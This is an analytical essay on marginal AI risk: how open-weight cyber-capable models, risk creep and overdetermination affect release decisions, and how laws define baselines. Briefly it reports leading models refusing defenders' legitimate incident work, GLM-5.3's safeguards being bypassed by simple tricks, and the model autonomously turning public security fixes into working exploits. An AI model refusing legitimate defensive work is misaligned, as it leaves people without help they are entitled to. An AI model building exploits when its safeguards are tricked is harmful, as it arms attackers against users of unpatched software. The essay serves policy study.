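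The calculation changes when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a skill gives attackers a 1% chance each month of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. Six months of early access add about 0.06 expected epidemics, or roughly 60,000 expected deaths. Delaying access until the substitute arrives may prevent the epidemic altogether if protection is ready by then, but if protection never comes, the delay only postpones a danger that keeps accumulating.

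L is hard to estimate because competitors may run into trouble or decide not to publish their weights, and the developer's own release may help them catch up sooner. A developer who says that others will have a skill "soon" should therefore give a range of dates and say who they expect will have it.

Lambert calls the lag a natural buffer and thinks it should be used to repair weaknesses. He argues that 3, 6 and 9 months are all short, and that strict rules against open models would slightly delay the inevitable while leading people to think they no longer needed to act. That is a reason to use the time well, but extra time still has value. By the formula, three more months are worth as much at the end of a delay as at the beginning, unless defences have improved.

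### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in April 2026. It expected other developers to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview soon, so it gave trusted defenders access first, through Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

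Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an example of how fast a well-staffed defender could work. It fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Many of those bugs might never have harmed anyone, so the count doesn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented.

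Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights later that month, four to five months after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model as a gift to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

Defenders had already used the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because the leading American models had refused to help. Safeguards that don't distinguish defenders from attackers reduce the value of a head start, and an open model can partly make up for that.

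In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

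Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that the window had closed, at least for abilities like those of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same tricks never worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

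It is less certain that GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Counting back Lee and Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months from October gives March or April, which is consistent with a match. The two models' best-known results on Firefox are harder to compare, because the researchers set different tasks and counted different kinds of success.

### What Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3

Attackers can learn of a flaw from its published fix, and fixes to open-source software are often public before users can install them. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and the update reaching users the patch gap.

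In a controlled experiment at Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that the model, working autonomously, produced functioning attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A shorter account, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), explains that an attacker could have read files on a victim's computer just by getting the victim to visit a malicious web page.

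Anthropic says that, until recently, the main limit on this kind of work was a shortage of people with the right expertise. In the company's own tests, its closed model Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3 then made similar work possible for anyone with the money and the computers.

The experiment also shows a weakness in giving defenders a head start. Defenders who use AI to find thousands of flaws must publish thousands of fixes, each with its own patch gap. A head start helps only if it is long enough to find the flaw, write the fix and deliver it. Delivery may take only days or weeks for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital's old equipment may never get the fix.

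### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

Lambert argued most strongly that fears about Mythos Preview were exaggerated. In July he wrote that publishing its weights at that point would have had relatively minor bad effects. In early autumn he went further, saying the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published them in April. He thought there would clearly have been more cyberattacks, but that it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

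His main evidence was GLM-5.3. By his account, it had crossed the same threshold of ability, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed. He contrasted this with warnings from April, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview.

A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, which people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

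Lambert rightly distinguishes software flaws from harm, noting that the Firefox attack in Epoch AI's experiment would still need victims to visit the attacker's page. A wave of disclosures may even be good news, because many come from defenders finding and fixing old flaws. Security staff who respond to emergencies were strained in October, but Lambert saw that as a sign that the system was working.

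Lambert's argument is weaker when he infers from GLM-5.3 that the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April mattered little. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models. If the weights of Mythos Preview had been published in April, attackers would have had the same ability before those flaws were fixed. A quiet September therefore shows, at most, that publishing such a model was tolerable after defenders had a head start. The restricted release may be the reason September was quiet.

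A month is also a short time, since attackers need to learn how to use a new model and those who steal data quietly may go unnoticed for much longer. But the alarming interpretation of October is uncertain too, because an increase in reported attacks soon after GLM-5.3 came out doesn't show that attackers used GLM-5.3, or that they would have failed with older tools.

### Telling an acceleration from a step change

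In an acceleration, attacks happen earlier than they otherwise would have. The added harm from an early release is then roughly h × L, and once the substitute arrives, the world is much as it would have been without the release. In a step change, harm rises well beyond what the earlier trend would have produced within a few months, or takes a form from which people can't easily recover.

To see how the difference can be measured, suppose there are 100 damaging attacks a month and the number grows by 5% a month. After six months, it would reach 134. If a new open-weight model raises the number to 134 at once and growth then continues as before, the model has brought attacks forward by six months. A jump to 300 would equal almost two years of growth, and calling it "acceleration" would be misleading.

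To apply this to 2026, researchers would need to count attacks that did damage rather than disclosed flaws, because disclosures also rise when defenders work harder. They would need counts for several months before and after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and again around Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. They should study both releases because a single jump could have another cause, such as a large theft by an experienced gang in the same month.

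It would also help to know who the attackers were. If most of the increase came from experienced groups working faster, that would fit an acceleration. If people without training began to break into power companies, the skill would have reached attackers who were not part of the old trend. Investigators sometimes find traces of the tools an attacker used, but the developer of an open model has no record of its use on a private computer.

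The best way to test Lambert's claim would be to compare programs that defenders had checked with Mythos Preview before August to similar programs that nobody had checked. The unchecked programs most closely resemble the software of April. If attackers with open models did much more damage to the unchecked programs, the head start mattered, and an open-weight Mythos Preview would probably have been worse than GLM-5.3 was. If the damage was about equal, Lambert would have a stronger case. The comparison would have to account for Anthropic's choice of important software, which attracts more attackers.

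### The cryptography findings

In December 2026 the same question of timing arose for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. An AI may be able to do harm here just by finding a new mathematical idea, without attacking any computer. Such an idea spreads more easily than a model because it can fit into a few pages.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already replacing its older methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand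 quantum computers. AI could therefore test the new methods before everyone depended on them.

The later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

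According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Trump administration wanted the companies to go further and asked them to pause this research after they told the National Security Agency (NSA) about their unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

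*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research, on the grounds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that slowing legitimate research doesn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It supports careful disclosure, with time to repair systems before details become public. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. The article discloses that she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

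Goldwasser's argument is strongest if adversaries are likely to find the weaknesses on their own. In that case, a pause would barely change L but would delay defenders in learning which systems to replace first. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, although it's unclear from the statement whether both found the same ones.

If theft is the more likely route, the officials have a better case. Nobody can steal a result that a company hasn't produced, so a pause could lengthen L by months, giving banks and governments time to replace vulnerable systems. Some of the harm would also be irreversible, because a spy who has recorded encrypted messages can read them years later if the encryption method fails. Replacing the method now protects only new messages.

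Even if Goldwasser is right that the discoveries will spread, the value of a pause depends on how quickly they would spread without one. The time between the two companies' discoveries would be some of the best available evidence of this speed, but the companies are keeping the exact dates secret.

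## When each model adds little and all together add much

As a capability spreads, more developers can truthfully say that their new model adds little risk. Total risk can still become very high in two ways. In risk creep, small increases build up from one release to the next. In overdetermination, several developers' models are each enough to cause the same harm, so stopping any one developer hardly changes the outcome. Better measurement can expose risk creep, but overdetermination remains a problem even when everyone measures correctly.

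### Ten releases of 5%

Suppose there are 100 successful attacks a year, and no company may release a model that raises the number by more than 10%. Companies then release ten models, one after another, and each raises the current number by 5%. Every release is within the limit, but together they raise the number of attacks by 63%, to 163 a year (100 × 1.05¹⁰).

The limit fails because each developer starts counting from the level the previous release left. It also becomes looser over time, because the first release adds 5 attacks a year and the tenth adds almost 8, although both count as 5%. A developer could even get around it on purpose by splitting a 12% increase in attacks, which would break the limit, across two releases that add about 6% each.

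In a LessWrong post, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger called marginal risk an excuse for building dangerous systems. He argued that small increases in risk add up, and that they add up faster when more companies contribute. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk grows by about 10% a month.

Small steps are also hard to detect. If novices succeed at a task 20% of the time and a new model raises this to 21%, a trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 people in total. After ten models that each raised the success rate by the same proportion, novices would succeed about 33% of the time, and a trial comparing the tenth model with what was available before the first would need only about 190 people in each group. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could honestly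 report "no significant difference" ten times in a row. Raman and colleagues want developers to treat small detectable increases as a reason to look harder for other dangers, though they don't consider every detectable increase intolerable.

The increases don't always accumulate. If defenders reduce attacks by 5% after each release, the total after ten releases is about 2% lower than at the start. But somebody has to measure the total to know whether this is happening, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved the problem of how to do this while companies measure risk in different ways.

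### Gradual and sudden erosion

Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which several companies each relax their safeguards a little. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, so the rise in total risk may go unnoticed. They also describe a "race to the bottom", in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly lower theirs to stay competitive, so that the least responsible company sets the industry's standard.

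In a race to the bottom, the companies that follow can add more risk than the one that starts it. Suppose that five companies each face 20 attempts at misuse and block 95% of them, so 5 of the 100 attempts succeed. One company then cuts its blocking rate to 50%, which raises the total to 14 if attackers don't switch models. The other four argue that attackers will now use the weakest model anyway, and cut their own rates to 55%. If all attackers do switch to the weakest model, 50 attempts succeed whether or not the other four lower their safeguards. If none switch, 46 succeed, which is 41 more than at the start. The four followers account for 32 of those, and the first company for 9.

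Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that AI companies were loosening their protections in the race to be first. One example was Anthropic's rewritten policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so this is evidence of eroding commitments, which may or may not lead to weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar change at Google DeepMind. The paper lowered the company's score for defining how much risk it tolerates because the September 2025 framework allows comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

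Williams and colleagues think both kinds of erosion are plausible unless a regulator or another outside body steps in. They expect public backlash to come more slowly if the decline is gradual, although researchers or journalists might notice the trend, especially after a visible accident.

### Limiting the total

One remedy for risk creep is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. In the example, the second release already brings the total increase over the original 100 attacks to 10.25%, which exceeds the limit. The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, partly addresses this by letting the baseline move if defences improve or dangerous information becomes easier to find, but not because other companies have released dangerous language models. This would remove a main cause of risk creep while still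 accounting for real progress in defence, but it doesn't settle who should act when several companies have together pushed the risk over the limit.

Another remedy is to cap the total risk from all models. Older industries offer only a partial precedent, because their limits usually apply to one system at a time. In the British nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems*, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Twenty plants just within the upper limit would together have a risk of about 1 in 500 a year. A limit on each AI model would likewise allow the total risk to grow with the number of models.

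A limit on all models together would close the gap, but someone would have to measure the total and decide who must stop when it reaches the maximum. Otherwise, the companies that released models first would use up most of the allowance. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% agreed that third parties should set such limits. Almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to stop developing or offering a model as soon as it crossed one, though that is little evidence that a company would do so.

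A third possibility is a budget for how much all companies together may increase the risk in a given period. If the budget were 10% a year, ten equal releases could each add just under 1%. Krueger wrote that he had not seen anyone propose a limit on the rate of increase. *CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget", but it divides the acceptable risk among the components of a single AI system, not among companies or years.

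A budget would stop companies from getting around the rule by splitting a release into smaller steps. But risk that grows by 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, so total risk would still need a limit. Companies would also have a reason to understate how much of the budget they had used, as they do with any limit that depends on their own estimates.

### Three developers who are each enough

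A reader of Krueger's post worked out an example in which counting correctly doesn't help. Three developers are trying to build an AI so powerful that it could kill everyone, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The first such system decides the outcome. There is a 10% chance that it is well enough aligned with human interests to spare humanity and prevent later dangerous systems, and a 90% chance of disaster. With n developers:

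chance of disaster = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that a disaster would be almost as likely without it. Their marginal risks add up to only 8.6 points, so about 81 of the 89 points don't appear in any developer's figure. Adding up the effects of removing each skill counted some of the harm twice for the two complementary skills discussed earlier, but here the same method leaves out most of the harm. The Shapley value would give each developer an equal share of 29.8 points, but that share doesn't measure how much the risk would fall if one developer stopped.

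Even the 2.9 points are small only by comparison. With about 8 billion people alive, they amount to 230 million expected deaths.

Krueger had argued that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. In the example it is 31 times smaller. He accepted the correction but replied that his rule works better when the risks are lower. Lower risks make disaster less overdetermined. If each developer had only a 10% chance of building the system, the chance of disaster would be 24.4% with three developers and 17.1% with two, so removing one would cut the risk by nearly a third.

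Each developer also adds less risk if the developers tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because they use similar technology. Suppose one breakthrough would let all three developers build the system, and without it all three would fail. The chance of disaster is then 72% with one developer or with three, so no single developer adds to the risk already created by the other two.

The table also shows why it is hard for developers to stop one at a time. The first to stop gives up its whole business but lowers the risk by only 2.9 points, while the second lowers it by 14.4 and the last by 72. Because the developers are substitutes as sources of danger, their decisions to stop are complements, meaning that each one lowers the risk more when others have already stopped.

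### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer might use these numbers to argue as follows:

1. If I don't build this system, someone else will build one that is just as dangerous.
2. Theirs will cause the same harm, and just as soon.
3. So the harm will be the same whether or not I build mine.
4. If an act makes no difference to a harm, the harm is no reason to avoid the act.

Therefore, the developer concludes, the danger is no reason for me not to build the system.

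The first premise is rarely certain. In the example, there is a 4% chance that neither of the other two developers succeeds, and this chance accounts for all of the 230 million expected deaths. The second premise ignores the value of delay and works badly for accidents, as discussed earlier. Even if the first three steps are all true, the conclusion still depends on the fourth, which is a claim about morality and not about AI.

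The philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked such reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl and eats the beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers lose as much food as before, but each bandit can now say that he did no one noticeable harm. Glover thought it absurd that dividing the theft this way could excuse it. Each bandit still took 100 beans and is responsible for that share of the hunger.

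The bean example is a good parallel for risk creep. A model that raises the success rate of attacks from 20% to 21% has a real effect, even if no affordable trial could detect it, and that effect matters when many companies release similar models.

The bean example fits overdetermination less well, because every bean makes the theft slightly larger. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, so if we judged each act only by the difference it makes, we would conclude that neither harmed him, although he was murdered. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He limited the set to the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted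 differently, which excludes bystanders. In the example of the three developers, that group is all three.

Parfit did not think that belonging to such a group always makes an act wrong. In another of his cases, someone has already drunk a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save someone else's life by an act that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thought the second person should do it, because it saves a life and does the dying man no harm. A developer who expects to do some good in a race that others have made unavoidable may see itself as the second person, but its rivals are still deciding what to do, whereas the poisoned man had already drunk the poison.

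### But-for causation and the asbestos mines

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, which is called the "but for" test. If it would have, the defendant did not cause it under this test. The test makes the same comparison as marginal risk, but after the event, and it has the same problem with overdetermination.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, each run by a different company. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have become ill even if it had protected him, because the other four did not. Under a strict but-for test, all five would escape liability, although the worker would have stayed healthy if any four had protected him. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable anyway.

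Other cases have led courts to similar exceptions. American courts have held people liable for carelessly starting a fire even when a second fire would have burned down the same property at the same time. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), Britain's highest court considered workers with mesothelioma whose employers had each exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the illness, so the court ruled that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. The but-for test failed there for lack of proof, but in the example of the five mines it fails even if everyone knows exactly what happened.

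AI companies have sometimes written a but-for test into their policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined catastrophic risks as devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Read literally, this definition would exclude a disaster that either of two models could have caused. Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely enables" an attack would exclude it too. Anthropic largely avoided the problem by leaving other companies' language models out of its baseline.

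Williams and colleagues suggest that a company could increase its legal liability by weakening its safeguards to match a rival's. Because it had already protected against the danger, it would struggle to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. They do not offer a full legal analysis. The threat of a lawsuit also may not be enough to prevent the worst harms. A court can order a company to compensate the victim of a fake intimate image, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and if everyone died there would be no court to hear the case.

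### Why a careful developer might stay in the race

The best case for marginal reasoning is that a company that stops alone may lose its staff, income and influence while the danger stays almost the same. This argument doesn't require the company to deny responsibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and says that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

A commenter on Krueger's post similarly argued that people join the race because they think they improve the odds of a good outcome, not because they think they add only a little risk. Krueger replied that he was attacking the concept and the risks it is used to justify, not any particular person's reasons.

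Now suppose that one of the three developers is more careful, and that its system would have a 40% chance of turning out well instead of 10%. The careful developer finishes first about a third of the time. The chance of disaster is then 79.4% if it stays in the race and 86.4% if it leaves. Its marginal risk is negative, even though its own system would have a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

The careful developer reduces the total risk by staying only if its chance of a good outcome is at least about 19%, nearly twice that of the others. A company may easily believe it meets this condition when it doesn't, because it has reasons to think its own safeguards are better than its rivals'. If all three developers wrongly think they are the careful one, they all stay in the race for the sake of safety, and the chance of disaster is still 89.3%.

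Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

### What stopping might change

All these calculations assume that the other developers would carry on as before if one company stopped. But if the careful developer's departure had more than about an 8% chance of persuading the other two to stop for good, leaving would reduce the risk more than staying. Nobody knows the real chance, and it would be lower if the company stopped quietly or if its rivals hired its staff.

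Williams and Freund, who think a pause by Anthropic could have pushed others to act, add that by Anthropic's own logic the company should press harder for regulation. Its efforts so far seem inadequate to them, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues more bluntly that a company that believes it has to race towards a technology with a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe should be begging world leaders to end the race.

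*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' future systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The first premise of "if I don't, someone else will" would then be true only because every company believes it. Each company may also take more risks when it has more competitors. If the chance of a good outcome were 30% with two developers but only 10% with three, the third would add 22 percentage points to the chance of disaster instead of 2.9.

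Whether the companies could agree to stop depends on what each wants. Krueger pointed out that a developer who believed its own project carried an 80% risk of extinction would have little reason to go ahead even if it had no rivals. The problem would then resemble a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each can catch only a hare alone. Neither has a reason to leave if he trusts the other to stay. Companies in this position mainly need assurance that the others will stop too. But a company that thinks its own project is fairly safe, or that the prize is worth the danger, may want to continue because its rivals have stopped. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where promises aren't enough and someone has to enforce the agreement.

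In an open letter, some employees of AI companies called for governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says the evidence is too uncertain to tell how severe the risks from automated AI research will be, but supports preparing now. In case pacing becomes necessary, it recommends that governments define in advance the point at which such research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to respond once they pass that point.

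Besides stopping alone or continuing, a company can offer to stop if its rivals do. It loses little if they refuse, and their agreement could remove nearly all of the risk. The offer works only if each company can check that the others have stopped, and at present companies can't even reliably compare one another's safeguards.

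## Baselines written into law

A law is harder to change than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes. When legislators define what counts as already available, the baseline they choose may therefore last for years.

The definitions can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a new model gives a clear, step-by-step answer to a question about a chemical weapon. The facts in the answer are all public but scattered across 30 scientific papers. An open-weight model gives much the same answer. The new model adds almost nothing beyond the open-weight one, but it may add a lot beyond the papers, because it spares the user the work of finding, checking and combining the facts.

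### California's exclusion

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

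A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

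The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already get in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is any AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The term has no minimum size and includes open-weight models. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the substitute, but not a rival's chatbot or a free downloadable model.

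When applied to information, this is close to a pre-AI baseline, but it isn't tied to a year. A paper published in 2027 will count as a public source, but a model published that year won't. As under Anthropic's first policy, developers can't use each other's releases to raise the baseline.

In the invented case, the open-weight model is irrelevant under SB 53, and the exclusion depends on whether 30 papers contain the answer in a "substantially similar form". They probably don't, since the model helps the user mainly by putting the facts in order. But the act doesn't define the phrase, and a developer could argue that the same facts are the same information wherever they appear. If one review article set out all the steps, the exclusion would almost certainly apply.

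The exclusion also covers only information. A model that suggests why a user's experiment failed is giving advice that no paper contains. If a model carries out a cyberattack itself, the exclusion does not protect its developer, even if the method is described online.

Other AI models might still enter the baseline in two ways. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, it is unclear under the act whether the source is the website or the chatbot. If it is the website, the exclusion will grow as people publish more AI-written text. A developer could also argue that a model that adds nothing beyond what a free model provides does not "materially contribute" to an attack. A court that followed the reasoning in the asbestos cases described earlier would probably reject this argument, because several contributions to the same harm can each be material.

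### The vetoed bill

SB 53 doesn't forbid any release, so its exclusion mainly affects what companies have to assess and disclose. The year before, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Under that bill, a mistake about the baseline could have kept a harmless model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

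An early draft contained a direct counterfactual test, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were, roughly, the largest ones. Because the test says "a covered model" rather than "this model", the natural reading is that the comparison is with a world that has no covered models at all. The existence of one dangerous covered model therefore could not exempt another that was equally dangerous, whereas it could under Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

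The final text of SB 1047 instead excluded harm from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get from public sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A reader of the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* pointed out that this exclusion was narrower than many people thought, because a developer could still be liable for harm from public information that an ordinary person couldn't get. In the invented case, an ordinary person could download the 30 papers but would struggle to pick them out of thousands of others. The "ordinary person" wording therefore accounts better than SB 53 for the gap between public information and usable ability. It fits trained attackers less well, since a chemist might find the papers easily and gain little from the model.

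The open-weight model would have counted as a public source only if it was not covered. In general, a model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The new model's answer would have been excluded if the open-weight model cost $90 million to train, but would have counted against the new model if the open-weight model cost $110 million and passed the computing threshold. Attackers could download the open-weight model just as easily in both cases. The exclusion would also have covered more answers each year as cheaper models improved.

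### New York and Congress

When New York's legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) in June 2025, it contained no exclusion for public information. It relied on a test of causation. If a person used a model to do harm, the harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if:

1. those activities were a substantial factor in the harm,
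2. the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and
3. the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

Neither the papers nor the open-weight model would automatically have excused the developer in the invented case. But the developer could have disputed the third condition by arguing that an attacker it refused would have downloaded the open-weight model instead. The open-weight model's developer could have made the same argument about the first developer's model, so this version still had the problem of overdetermination.

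The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies California's exclusion almost word for word. It also drops a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment that made those changes in March 2026.

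Both versions let a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a particular harm. The amended definition excludes open-weight models from public sources, but a developer could still argue that one was responsible for a disaster.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July, repeats the exclusion but changes the definition around it. California's law refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the bill refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", a phrase that doesn't rule out AI models as public sources. A developer could argue that a free open-weight model makes the help in the invented case publicly available. But under the exclusion a few lines later, foundation models don't count as public sources. If Congress passed the bill in this form, a court might have to decide which of the two baselines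 applies to weapons.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how to comply. The Code separates security measures, which protect a model's weights from theft and tampering, from safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

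The Code appears to allow a comparison with open-weight models when setting security requirements. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, requires robust security only for models whose capabilities are "not inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's framework uses the same reasoning. The exemption is fairly narrow, because a model that equals the best open-weight model still needs protection.

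This rule compares whole models, so the single answer in the invented case wouldn't decide the outcome. The rule could also go wrong if the new model is worse than the open-weight one at most tasks but better at chemistry. METR's wording doesn't specify which capabilities matter, and open models can lag further in some skills than in others.

For safety measures, Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a developer may compare its model with a competitor's. The doubt may come partly from how the risks are described. In METR's template, the risk from weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", with no baseline given for the comparison. The new model's answer lowers the barrier for someone who has only the 30 papers, but hardly changes it for someone who has the open-weight model.

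The template contains another comparison, for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Their developers can skip the outside evaluation and the full reassessment every six months that other models may need. The developer has to match a safe model, so matching a dangerous open-weight model would not qualify.

### Foreign availability

US export control has an older and much more detailed test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets it out in BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. An exporter can use these rules to argue that a national-security control achieves nothing because foreign buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Four conditions must hold:

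1. The country in question can actually get the item.
2. The item comes from a source outside the United States.
3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
4. Its quality is comparable in function, performance, service life and any other respect that matters to the control.

The exporter has to support the claim with evidence, such as sales receipts, foreign catalogues, eyewitness reports or an independent laboratory's comparison of the two products. BIS then collects its own evidence, including from the intelligence agencies, and makes a recommendation. The Secretary of Commerce decides, normally within four months of the start of the assessment.

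If the claim succeeds, the Secretary removes the licence requirement or approves the licence that BIS had refused, unless there is a separate foreign-policy reason to refuse it. The president can override this for six months and extend the override by up to twelve more. In the meantime, the government must negotiate with supplier countries to end the item's availability. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the control. American officials therefore have to try to change foreign supply before they can treat it as fixed, whereas an AI company that compares its model with a rival's usually takes the rival's conduct as given.

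BIS also anticipated two problems that later appeared in AI. An item ordinarily isn't "available" to a friendly country if the only other supplier is an ally that cooperates with the United States in controlling it. By the same logic, a rival's model with equally good safeguards would not be a substitute. The rules also warn against approving repeated small shipments that together give the country enough to defeat the control, a form of risk creep.

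But the government exempted the encryption products that it moved from the military control list to the commercial one in 1996, so it never has to review their foreign availability. Encryption software is probably the older controlled item most similar to model weights, because anyone with one copy can make more.

The rules are also out of date. Their list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. Congress repealed most of the underlying statute in 2018, but the procedures were still in the federal regulations in June 2026.

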